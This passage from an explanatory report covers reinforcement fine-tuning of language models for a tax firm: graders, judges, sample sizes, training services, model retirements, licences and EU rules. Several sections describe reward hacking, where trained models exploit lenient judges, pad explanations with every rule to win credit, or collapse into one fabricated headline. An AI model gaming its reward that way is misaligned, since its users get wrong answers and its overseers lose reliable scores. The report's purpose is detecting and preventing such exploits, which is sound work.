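| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All five judges gave too much credit more often than too little. Giving too much credit is the worse error for training, because the model can learn to write whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

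Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a model with seven billion weights against two of these judges. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. A user who watched only the reward would have missed the problem with GPT-4o-mini, because its scores kept rising until about the end of the run. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

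The judge wrongly gave credit to three kinds of answers, in roughly equal numbers. Some met only part of a criterion that had several parts, some left the judge to infer the required point, and others were merely on the right topic. Splitting every compound criterion into separate ones should be an easy way to reduce the first kind of error.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and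 the model learned to include more of everything.

These results come from one training run per setting, and models also judged the final quality, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But the tax firm is likely to have the same problem. If its rubric lists ten things a letter should mention, the model will learn to mention all ten, so the rubric should also deduct points for false statements and irrelevant rules. An accountant should write the rubric, or at least correct it, because *RubricArmor* (2026) shows poor answers getting full marks from rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question.

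Judges also have biases that no rubric mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias may favour long answers, flattery or answers that praise themselves. Noise tends to cancel out over many rollouts, but bias doesn't, because the model can learn to increase it. When the researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The tax firm's run of 75 to 150 steps is short enough to avoid some of this, but not all.

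Whether a model exploits a flaw depends on how often the judge accepts it and how often the model produces it by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied these two rates for each of 14 known flaws before training. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw exploited in only six. Most of these runs started from a model that the researchers had trained to produce the flaws occasionally, because without that training it almost never did. A user can do the same check before training by sampling a few thousand answers from the model and counting the suspicious ones.

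There are two other partial remedies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines several judges, because a single judge is sensitive to the order and length of answers and varies between runs. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. One study in *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria during training, so that a fixed template no longer reliably earns a reward. All the rollouts for a prompt must be scored with the same reduced rubric, since GRPO compares their scores.

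### Rankings, reward models and user behaviour

GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts in a group, so a judge can also rank the eight rollouts from best to worst instead of scoring each one. The user then needs to supply only a short description of what they want, not reference answers. If the program turns the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.327, so the best rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.327 = +1.53.

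The main weakness of ranking is that the top-ranked answer gets the same +1.53 even if all eight rollouts are wrong. The model then learns to write whichever wrong answer looks best. Ranking is therefore better suited to style, where one version is always better than another, than to tax calculations. The order of the answers can influence the judge, so the program should shuffle them and preferably average the results over two or more orders.

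A reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, needs thousands of human comparisons even for simple style tasks. It can also give undeservedly high scores to text unlike its training data.

In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kyle Corbitt, who founded the training company OpenPipe, describes training a reward model on about 100,000 stories from the website Hacker News. The reward model predicted quite well how many upvotes a story would get, so Corbitt used it to train a language model to write titles. The titles slowly improved for about 100 steps. Then the average predicted score jumped from around 3 to around 180, because the language model had started giving every story the same title, which said Google was laying off 75% of its workforce. Corbitt fixed this by adding a second judge that gave a score of zero to any title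 the story didn't support.

Like upvotes, the behaviour of a firm's own staff is a signal the firm might want to use as a reward, for example a thumbs-up or the number of words an accountant changes in a draft. These signals cost nothing extra to collect, but an accountant normally sees one draft per question, while GRPO needs scores for all eight rollouts, so the firm would first have to train a reward model on the feedback. The signals are also ambiguous, since an accountant may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because they are in a hurry. It would be simpler for the tax firm to keep the corrected letters and use their final figures as new reference answers.

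### Why the reward has to meet certain conditions

OpenAI's guide lists several conditions a task should meet. OpenAI has closed the service to new users, but the conditions apply to other tools too because they follow from how the training works.

Experts should agree on the answers. To see why, let a be the chance that the grader rewards a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a right one. The average reward is then a for wrong answers and 1 − b for right ones, and the difference is

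J = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so it learns only from this difference. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the file is wrong 20% of the time because careful accountants disagree. Then a and b are both 0.2, and J is 0.6. If the file were no better than a coin toss, J would be 0 and the model would learn nothing.

Models can learn even when J is small. In an experiment cited in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, although Qwen models may have memorised some of that test. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The formula also assumes random errors. In another experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing a certain keyword, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean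 grader.

The model should succeed sometimes, and the scores should vary, because a group with identical rewards teaches it nothing. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight has mixed results is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Useful groups in a step of 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 9.1 |
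| 0.25 | 90% | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 1.2 |

With a success rate of 1%, the firm would pay for 128 rollouts per step, but the model would learn from only about ten of them. Sampling 64 rollouts per question would raise the chance of a mixed group to 47%, at eight times the sampling cost.

The firm should calculate the success rate for each question, because an average can be misleading. A model that gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time averages 50%, but it never produces a group with both right and wrong answers.

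OpenAI also recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, not just pass or fail. Partial credit can create differences within a group that has no fully correct answer. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences in score. If seven rollouts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight under pass/fail scoring. Random variation in a judge's scores can therefore cause a full-sized update. Using a few widely spaced score levels or leaving out the division reduces this problem.

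Finally, the answers should be hard to guess. Suppose the model reasons correctly in 20% of its rollouts and guesses in the rest. On a yes-or-no question, half of the guesses are right, so the grader rewards 20% + 40% = 60% of the rollouts, and two thirds of those are guesses. If the model has to give an exact figure and a guess is right one time in a hundred, fewer than 4% of the rewarded rollouts are guesses. So the firm should ask "How much can she deduct?" rather than "Can she deduct it?"

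Skewed data makes guessing even easier. If the answer to 80% of the firm's yes-or-no questions is "deductible", a model that always gives that answer will score 80%. OpenAI advises balancing the data or giving more weight to the rare cases.

### A grader for the tax firm

In OpenAI's security-policy example, the model's output has two fields, a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A program checks the verdict by exact match, a judge scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each counts for half of the reward. The tax firm can copy this design with a figure in place of the verdict:

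reward = 0.5 × match + 0.5 × explanation

where match is 1 if the figure is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the van cost 16,000, the rules allow a quarter of the cost in the first year, and the client uses the van 80% for business. The right figure is 16,000 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 3,200. The judge gets the relevant rule, the accountant's explanation, some sample answers with their scores, and a five-step scale like OpenAI's. An explanation gets 1 if it applies the right rule to the client's facts, 0.75 if it has a minor omission, 0.5 if a key detail is missing, 0.25 if it is mostly wrong, and 0 if it is completely wrong or invents a rule.

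A rollout with the right figure and a full explanation gets a reward of 1. One that leaves out the private use and gives 4,000 scores 0 for the figure and 0.5 for the explanation, which average to a reward of 0.25. Partial credit is reasonable because the answer is half right.

But a model could game this grader by writing explanations that list every deduction rule it knows. The list will include the right rule, and a lenient judge may give it full marks. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard question have the wrong figure. Seven have poor explanations that score 0.25, so each gets a reward of 0.125. The eighth lists all the rules, scores 1 and gets a reward of 0.5. Its advantage is +2.65, as large as if it had been the only correct answer. Once the model writes one such list by chance, training will make them more common, and they will spread to other questions. Lyu and colleagues likewise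 found that models exploited judges only on hard prompts, where a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

The firm can repair the grader by multiplying instead of adding:

reward = match × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation)

A rollout with the wrong figure now gets 0, however good its explanation looks. Corbitt's second judge worked the same way. However, the model no longer learns anything from groups with no right figure, so the firm should drop the questions that the model never gets right. A list of rules in the explanation can still raise the reward of a rollout with the right figure. To prevent this, the firm can tell the judge to give 0 to any explanation that cites a rule that doesn't apply, and add such a list to the sample answers with a score of 0. The program should also reject any answer with more than one figure in the field.

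Before training, an accountant should run some good answers and some deliberately bad ones through the grader and compare the grader's scores with their own. Corbitt recommends continuing these checks during training. The user trains for 30 or 40 steps, reads some of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, corrects the rubric and starts again. This usually takes three to eight rounds before the full run. In Corbitt's experience, reward hacking is easy to spot in narrow tasks, because a model that finds a way to exploit the grader uses it everywhere.

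Corbitt sells this kind of training and may be somewhat optimistic. Users can easily notice when every story has the same title, but they may overlook answers that gradually become longer and less accurate, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The accountant should therefore compare answers from the trained and untrained models without using the rubric or knowing which model wrote each one.

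### How many examples

OpenAI's recommendation to start with several dozen to a few hundred examples assumes that they are high quality. Some researchers have succeeded with far fewer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem worked about as well as training on a set of 1,200 problems that included it. After about 1,400 training steps, the model's reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish, but the model still did well on test problems.

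One example can apparently be enough because training brings out skills the model already has, so the result depends heavily on the model. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight randomly chosen mathematics problems. By the time the training reward stopped rising, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32 points on MATH-500 and matched a run on 2,048 problems. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 11 points. It reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, compared with 170 for Qwen, and often gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't support, which suggests it had memorised them. Llama models needed at least 512 examples to improve substantially, as did Qwen models in some tests on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

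Tax questions from one country are probably closer to the graph puzzles than to school mathematics, so eight examples may not be enough. The firm's 400 are a reasonable number for a first run. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that training on examples of mixed difficulty required as few as a fifth as many as training on easy ones. If the reward quickly reaches its maximum while accuracy on other questions stays flat, more training steps are unlikely to help. Rahman and colleagues got better results from Llama by first training it to imitate worked reasoning, but imitating final solutions without the reasoning mostly failed.

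The firm also needs the 100 questions it has held back, though they measure accuracy only roughly. If the model gets 60 of them right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about five points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Comparing the same questions before and after training is more precise. Suppose the trained model gets 12 questions right that it used to get wrong, and 6 wrong that it used to get right. Its score rises by six points, but if each of those 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 would be improvements about 12% of the time. The firm would need a larger gain or more test questions to be confident that training helped.

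Questions from the same client, or about the same transaction, should all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the model can do well on the test by remembering a similar case. The firm should use the test set only once, at the end. OpenAI's service keeps the three versions of the model with the highest validation scores, and the firm should choose between them using a separate set of questions, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high.

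### Rewards without labels

A user with many questions and no checked answers can use majority voting. The program samples several rollouts for each question, treats the most common final answer as correct and rewards the rollouts that agree with it. This can work at first, even though the rewards come from the model's own answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because the model's wrong answers differ from one another when it is unsure. If two of eight rollouts agree on a wrong figure and the other six give six different wrong figures, the program rewards two wrong answers but correctly gives 0 to the other six.

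The trouble is that voting can only strengthen what the model already tends to say. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show this with a simple formula. If the majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the best possible policy after one step gives it the probability

p' = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

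Each such step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, whether or not the answer is correct.

In He and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, training by majority vote at first kept up with training on true answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 training problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking.

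The stable runs didn't work by finding the right answers to the training problems. In one test, nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong and stayed wrong, but the model still improved on other mathematics problems.

In Rahman and colleagues' tests, majority voting worked only for the models with extra mathematics training. Self-certainty, which rewards the model for being confident in each token, ended in collapse in every setting. Majority voting carries a further risk for the tax firm, because a model's most common answer to a tax question may be last year's rule or another country's, and voting would make the model more confident in that mistake.

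A few labels can help a lot if the user chooses the right problems to label. In one study in *Checking the Checkers*, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. If the firm had 2,000 more questions without answers, an accountant could check 400 of them, perhaps starting with those on which the model's votes are most evenly split. That selection would miss mistakes the model makes consistently, so the accountant should also check some questions on which the model always gives the same answer.

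Another kind of label-free reward measures only surface features of the text. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 medical prompts. The reward rose with the length of the answer, up to 50 words, and with the share of different words, plus a bonus for punctuation. Fifty different words in any order, followed by a full stop, would therefore get the highest possible score. The run took two to three hours on one GPU, and the average answer grew from 34 to 63 tokens. Mishra and colleagues saw no obvious loss of accuracy in five sample questions, but they acknowledge that the reward ignores medical correctness.

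## What access to the model each route requires

Even with a good grader, training requires someone who can change the model's weights. Most people use large language models through an API, a service that takes requests from other programs. An ordinary API only returns answers, which the user can score but can't use to train the model. Users who don't hold the weights can pay one of several companies that do to run the training.

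### The five operations

Training with GRPO or a similar rule takes five operations:

1. Sample answers from the current model.
2. Score the answers.
3. Compute the log-probability of every token in them.
4. Compute gradients for A and B, and update the adapter.
5. Serve the updated model, to the sampler after each step and to its eventual users after the last one.

Scoring needs only the text of the answers, so the user can always do it. An ordinary API can also supply the samples, but often not the log-probabilities. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026), a talk about training agents, gives the example of an API that hides the model's reasoning. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, the user can get log-probabilities for at most 50 of the 2,050 tokens that the reward applies to. The user can still evaluate such a model, because evaluation needs only the answers.

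The trainer also needs the exact tokens the model sampled. Turning tokens into text and back can produce a different sequence, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The template that formats a conversation may also drop a line break. In either case, the trainer computes probabilities for tokens the model never sampled. Brown describes the resulting errors as especially subtle late in large runs.

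Training a LoRA adapter requires gradients, and computing those gradients means working backwards through the model's frozen weights. The owner of a closed model keeps those weights private, so a user can't train an adapter for it from its outputs alone, even if the API returned every token with its log-probability.

Whoever runs the base model also has to agree to load the adapter for serving, because the adapter only works when a program adds BA to the original W.

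### Own or rented hardware

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can perform all five operations, and the software is free. TRL runs on anything from one GPU to several machines, according to training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026). NeMo-RL, an open-source trainer from Nvidia, has supported LoRA with GRPO since February 2026.

Renting a GPU for a small run is cheap. Beam, a company that rents out GPUs, charges $1.30 an hour for an 80 GB A100 and estimates that this GPU can train on 14 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a job of 50 million tokens would take about three and a half hours and cost under $5. Beam estimates that the same job would cost $20 on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training API.

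Beam has an interest in this comparison, and its estimate covers only the trainer. A reinforcement learning run also has to generate the answers it trains on, which may take longer than the training. Beam itself recommends renting only to users who already have working training code. A firm that pays a developer for two days to get the code running will spend far more than the $15 it saves.

Large models cost much more to train. Brown describes training GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on long coding tasks with 28 machines, and estimates that 1,000 steps would take three days and cost about $50,000, or about $25 per machine per hour. Brown works for Prime Intellect, which sells training. That cost might be reasonable for a company that already spends as much on coding agents every month. The tax firm doesn't need a run this large.

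An organisation with its own cluster and several teams may want its researchers to write the training loop while its engineers keep the cluster running. Google's OpenRL separates the two jobs with a training API that the organisation hosts itself. Anthony (2026) reports in *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* that Google released OpenRL as a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source infrastructure software. OpenRL needs Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, so it would be too much trouble for a firm with one small model.

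### Training APIs

With a hosted training API, the user writes the loop and the provider supplies the GPUs. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, a service launched in November 2026, divides a step into five calls. In the tax firm's case, they would work like this:

- sample() sends 16 questions to Together AI, which returns eight rollouts for each.
- your_reward() runs on the firm's own computer and compares the figures with the accountant's.
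- forward_backward() sends the advantages to Together AI, which computes the gradients.
- optim_step() uses the gradients to update the adapter.
- weights_sync() copies the new adapter to the sampler.

The firm's computer does very little work, so an ordinary laptop and internet connection are enough. If a rollout has about 500 tokens, a step produces 64,000 tokens. At 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its log-probability, that is about half a megabyte of data.

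Tinker works much the same way. Its basic calls are forward_backward, optim_step, sample and save_state, and users can download the adapters they save, according to Sacra's investor profile *Thinking Machines*. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, with a default rank of 32. This is a limitation for large supervised datasets but probably not for the tax firm, whose rewards would contain too little information to fill even a rank-1 adapter.

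The models available on Tinker change often. Sacra lists Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss and Kimi K2. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab added Inkling, its first model, in July 2026 and published the full weights. Users can therefore run adapters trained for Inkling elsewhere. By late November, the comparison site LLM Reference was tracking only three models on Tinker, the cheapest being Inkling 2 Mini at $0.50 per million output tokens. That list may be incomplete, since Thinking Machines Lab uses Qwen3.5-9B as the example in its documentation.

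At these prices, the tax firm would pay a little over $4 for its three passes, plus the cost of processing the questions. The passes produce 9,600 rollouts, or about 4.8 million tokens, at $0.50 per million for sampling and $0.40 per million for training. This is a rough estimate, since the two prices may be for different models. The firm will also need several runs, but the total should still be small compared with the cost of the accountant's time.

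Together AI offers Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and lets users train all the weights of some of them. It charges by the minute for GPU time instead of by the token, so the firm would pay for idle GPUs while a slow judge reads 128 letters. Tinker would charge nothing for that wait. But several LoRA runs can share the same GPUs on Together AI at no extra hourly cost, so the firm could try three learning rates for about the price of one. Together AI says its service is compatible with Tinker, which should make it easier to switch between the two.

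Microsoft and Fireworks AI have similar products. Microsoft put Programmed Training into public preview in November 2026 (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Fireworks AI has a hosted trainer with a forward-only mode, which computes the reference model's probabilities for GRPO without updating any weights. LoRA users may not need this mode, since the trainer can get the same probabilities by switching the adapter off.

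A training API can also train agents. The provider generates each turn, and the user's program runs the tools, such as a database search, and sends back the results. A firm that has built an agent on a commercial API may not have to rewrite it, because Prime Intellect's software gives the agent a substitute web address that behaves like the usual API. The software passes the agent's requests to the model in training and records the log-probabilities.

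Serving the model after training can cost far more than the training itself. Together AI has stopped offering LoRA adapters on its pay-per-token service and now serves them only on dedicated machines. At Beam's price, one A100 running day and night costs about $950 a month, over 200 times the estimated price of the training run. Running it for 40 hours a week would cut this to about $225. The tax firm could also download the adapter and run a model of seven or eight billion weights on a graphics card in its office.

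### Managed tuning services

A managed service also runs the training loop. The user uploads questions and a grader, and the provider samples answers, scores them, updates the model and serves the result. This route takes the least work but gives the user less control. OpenAI accepted at most 50,000 training examples, screened them automatically for safety before training, and required users to build their graders from the types it supported.

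Microsoft (2026), which sells access to OpenAI models through its Azure cloud, offers exact-match graders, graders written in Python, graders that run on the user's own server, and model judges such as GPT-4.1. The user can also set the number of passes through the data and a compute multiplier. Microsoft recommends starting with 10 to 100 examples and changing one setting at a time.

Costs can be hard to predict because the provider decides how much sampling to do. According to Microsoft's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the service pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000. The user can then use the latest version of the model or resume training with no further cost limit. A small firm should probably set a much lower limit.

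With a closed model, the user receives the name of a new model to use in API requests, but never the trained weights. Some managed services, including Amazon's Bedrock, also fine-tune open-weight models. Before paying for one, the user should ask whether they can download the adapter.

| | Own or rented hardware | Training API | Managed tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | User | Provider, when the user's program asks | Provider |
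| Scoring | User | User | Provider, usually, with the user's grader |
| Log-probabilities | User | Provider | Provider |
| Gradients and updates | User | Provider, with the user's training rule | Provider |
| Serving | User or any host | Provider, or any host after download | Provider |
| Who keeps the adapter | User | User can download it from Tinker and Together AI | Provider, if the model is closed |
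| Models | Any open-weight model | Open-weight models on the provider's list | A few closed models, mostly for existing customers, and some open-weight ones |
| Price | $1.30 an hour for an A100 (Beam) | $0.40 per million training tokens (Tinker), or by the GPU-minute (Together AI) | Varies, with a pause at $5,000 (Microsoft) |

A training API probably suits the tax firm best. The firm could try its grader within a day or two without managing GPUs, and it could take the adapter with it if the provider raised its prices.

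### How OpenAI's service ended

OpenAI's service shows what can go wrong when the provider keeps the model. It began as a test programme in December 2024, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*, and opened to customers in May 2025 with o4-mini, the only model it ever supported. The later dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists planned shutdowns, and from the November 2026 version of that list.

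| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 22, 2026 | OpenAI announces that o4-mini and its tuned versions will shut down in October |
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
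| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with models tuned from them |

The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead as planned. The independent site endoflife.date lists o4-mini as ended on October 23, and OpenAI no longer lists it among its upcoming shutdowns.

Customers can still start training jobs until the January 2027 deadline, but they can no longer use reinforcement learning, because o4-mini was the only model they could train by reward and it is no longer available. The remaining option is mostly supervised fine-tuning of models such as GPT-4.1, which will also be available only for a short time, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on January 5 will be able to use the result for nine days.

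OpenAI gave customers six months' notice of the October shutdown, its usual minimum for a generally available model, but that was only 11 months after the service opened. A customer who trained a model on the first day could use it for about 17 months at most, and one who trained in March 2026 had about seven. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user asked whether the money and compute spent on a tuned model would be wasted once its base model was no longer available. It mostly would be. OpenAI says it can sometimes sell dedicated capacity for continued use after a shutdown, but customers have to negotiate this with its sales team.

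OpenAI suggested replacing tuned versions of o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model without the customer's training. It may still do better than the tuned o4-mini, but since the shutdown, customers can compare the two only if they saved the old model's answers to a set of test questions. Those who want to keep training an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning can use gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025.

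### Closed models at other companies

Microsoft's customers got more time with the same model. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule gave October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for the base o4-mini model, but existing customers can keep training it until at least April 16, 2027 and can use their tuned versions until October 16, 2027. Two firms that trained the same model on the same data could therefore lose their tuned versions almost a year apart, depending on which company they bought it from. Retiring a tuned model is a business decision, since its weights would run just as well after the base model is retired.

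Microsoft had already made a similar exception for supervised fine-tuning. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), it extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in February 2026 for current customers, hundreds of whom had used tuned versions.

Under Microsoft's schedule, new customers lost the ability to train o4-mini when the base model retired in October. Microsoft says reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 became generally available in May 2026, but only by invitation. The base version of GPT-5 is due to retire from Azure on February 6, 2027, and the June schedule did not give tuned versions any extra time. The tax firm should ask for its tuned model's retirement date in writing before it accepts an invitation.

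Amazon started offering reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock in December 2025 with its closed model Nova 2 Lite, and added open-weight models in 2026. At that time, neither Google nor Anthropic ran a public service that trained its models using a customer's grader. Google let customers tune Gemini models on example answers, and Anthropic had allowed the same for one older model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon. These offers change quickly, so what is available now may differ.

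### Why an adapter needs its own base model

A user who owns an adapter still depends on the base model. An adapter sometimes doesn't fit another model. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token, and each layer of Qwen2.5-7B outputs 3,584. An adapter's matrix A has one column for each number it receives, so an adapter trained for the Llama model can't process the Qwen model's numbers.

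A and B were trained to correct one particular W. In another model, even one with matching sizes, the same position among the 4,096 numbers can mean something quite different, so adding the old BA there is closer to adding noise than to adding a skill. Two versions of the same model may be similar enough for an adapter to keep some of its effect, but the user would have to test this. Tian and colleagues used an old adapter as a starting point in another model and trained it further, which is more realistic than using it unchanged.

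The questions, the checked answers, the grader and most of the training code do carry over to a new base model. If the tax firm keeps these in good order, changing models takes a few more training runs and some of the accountant's time. The accountant has to check the grader again, because the new model makes different mistakes and may exploit a flaw in the grader that the old one didn't. The firm should also test the new model before training it. If it already beats the old tuned model, the firm may no longer need an adapter.

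Companies that host open-weight models retire them too. Microsoft's June schedule listed DeepSeek-R1 for retirement from its service in August 2026. But a user who has downloaded an adapter can take it to another host or run it at home, because the base weights are public. It is safest to keep a copy of the exact base model with the adapter. A copy of a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

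### Licences

The base model's licence still applies when a user owns the adapter, including on Together AI, which advertises "custom models you own". Open-weight models come with a wide range of licences.

Many models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets users tune the model, use it commercially, and redistribute it if they keep the legal notices. Other licences are stricter, and sometimes models in the same family have different ones. Qwen2.5-7B has an Apache licence, but Alibaba licenses Qwen2.5-3B, which many small LoRA experiments use, only for research and other non-commercial purposes. A firm that tests its grader on the 3B model and then uses that model commercially would break the licence.

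Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows most commercial use. A firm that makes a tuned version available to others must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". For Llama 4, Meta doesn't grant these rights, including the right to tune the model, to companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that other companies build with it.

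Using a closed model as a judge also means complying with its provider's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, and a judge's scores are outputs. A model that only answers tax questions for one firm's clients is unlikely to count as a competitor, but a general assistant trained on such scores and sold commercially is more likely to. Using an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b avoids these restrictions.

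### EU rules for people who tune models

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet duties such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies a model, for example by training an adapter, becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

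The tax firm's run is far below this threshold. Reinforcement learning with LoRA, including the sampling, takes about six operations per weight for each token, roughly the same as pretraining, so compute for the same model can be compared by counting tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at about 5 trillion. The firm's run has 4.8 million, about a millionth of that. Long prompts would add to the total, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold.

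If the user can't find out how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed number. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations for most models, and a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The tax firm's run takes

6 × 8 billion weights × 4.8 million tokens = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is still about 145,000 times below the lower threshold. A company that did cross the line would have to document only its own changes, not the whole model. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and don't bind the courts, but a court would have to read the Act very differently to catch a run this small.

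The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning finished products that use a model, regardless of the amount of training compute. A firm that tunes a model to sort job applications or assess people's credit can face strict requirements because the Act lists these uses as high-risk. Private tax advice isn't on that list, but if the tax firm lets clients chat with its model directly, it will normally have to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

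## What can be done without gradients or without the weights

A user who can't compute gradients can still make use of a grader. A user with write access to the weights can change them at random and move towards the changes that raise the reward. With a closed model, the user can still improve the prompt, choose among several answers, or train a small open-weight model to help the closed one. Since OpenAI shut down the only model its customers could train by reward, these are the main options for most users of closed models.

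### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies need writable weights and a way to run the model, but no gradients. In each step, a program makes many slightly different versions of the model, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the versions that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 versions. For version i, their program draws one random number per weight, which gives a list εᵢ, and tests the weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise. The update is

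θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the learning rate, N is the number of versions, and Zᵢ is the reward of version i, normalised like GRPO's advantage but across versions of the model instead of answers from one model. Each version always writes its most likely next token, so differences in reward come only from the weights.

The method stores no activations or optimiser state, so training needs little more memory than running the model. Most of the memory it saves compared with LoRA comes from not storing activations, so the saving matters most for long rollouts.

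Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 54.2% for the better of two GRPO settings. But their GRPO runs may have been weak. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, they got 37.3% with evolution strategies and 14.8% with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0% with evolution strategies and 56.4% with GRPO for the same model and puzzle, and GRPO was also slightly ahead in most of its other comparisons. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) later found evolution strategies ahead by two to five points on four tasks with Qwen3-4B. The two methods probably reach similar accuracy when both have good settings.

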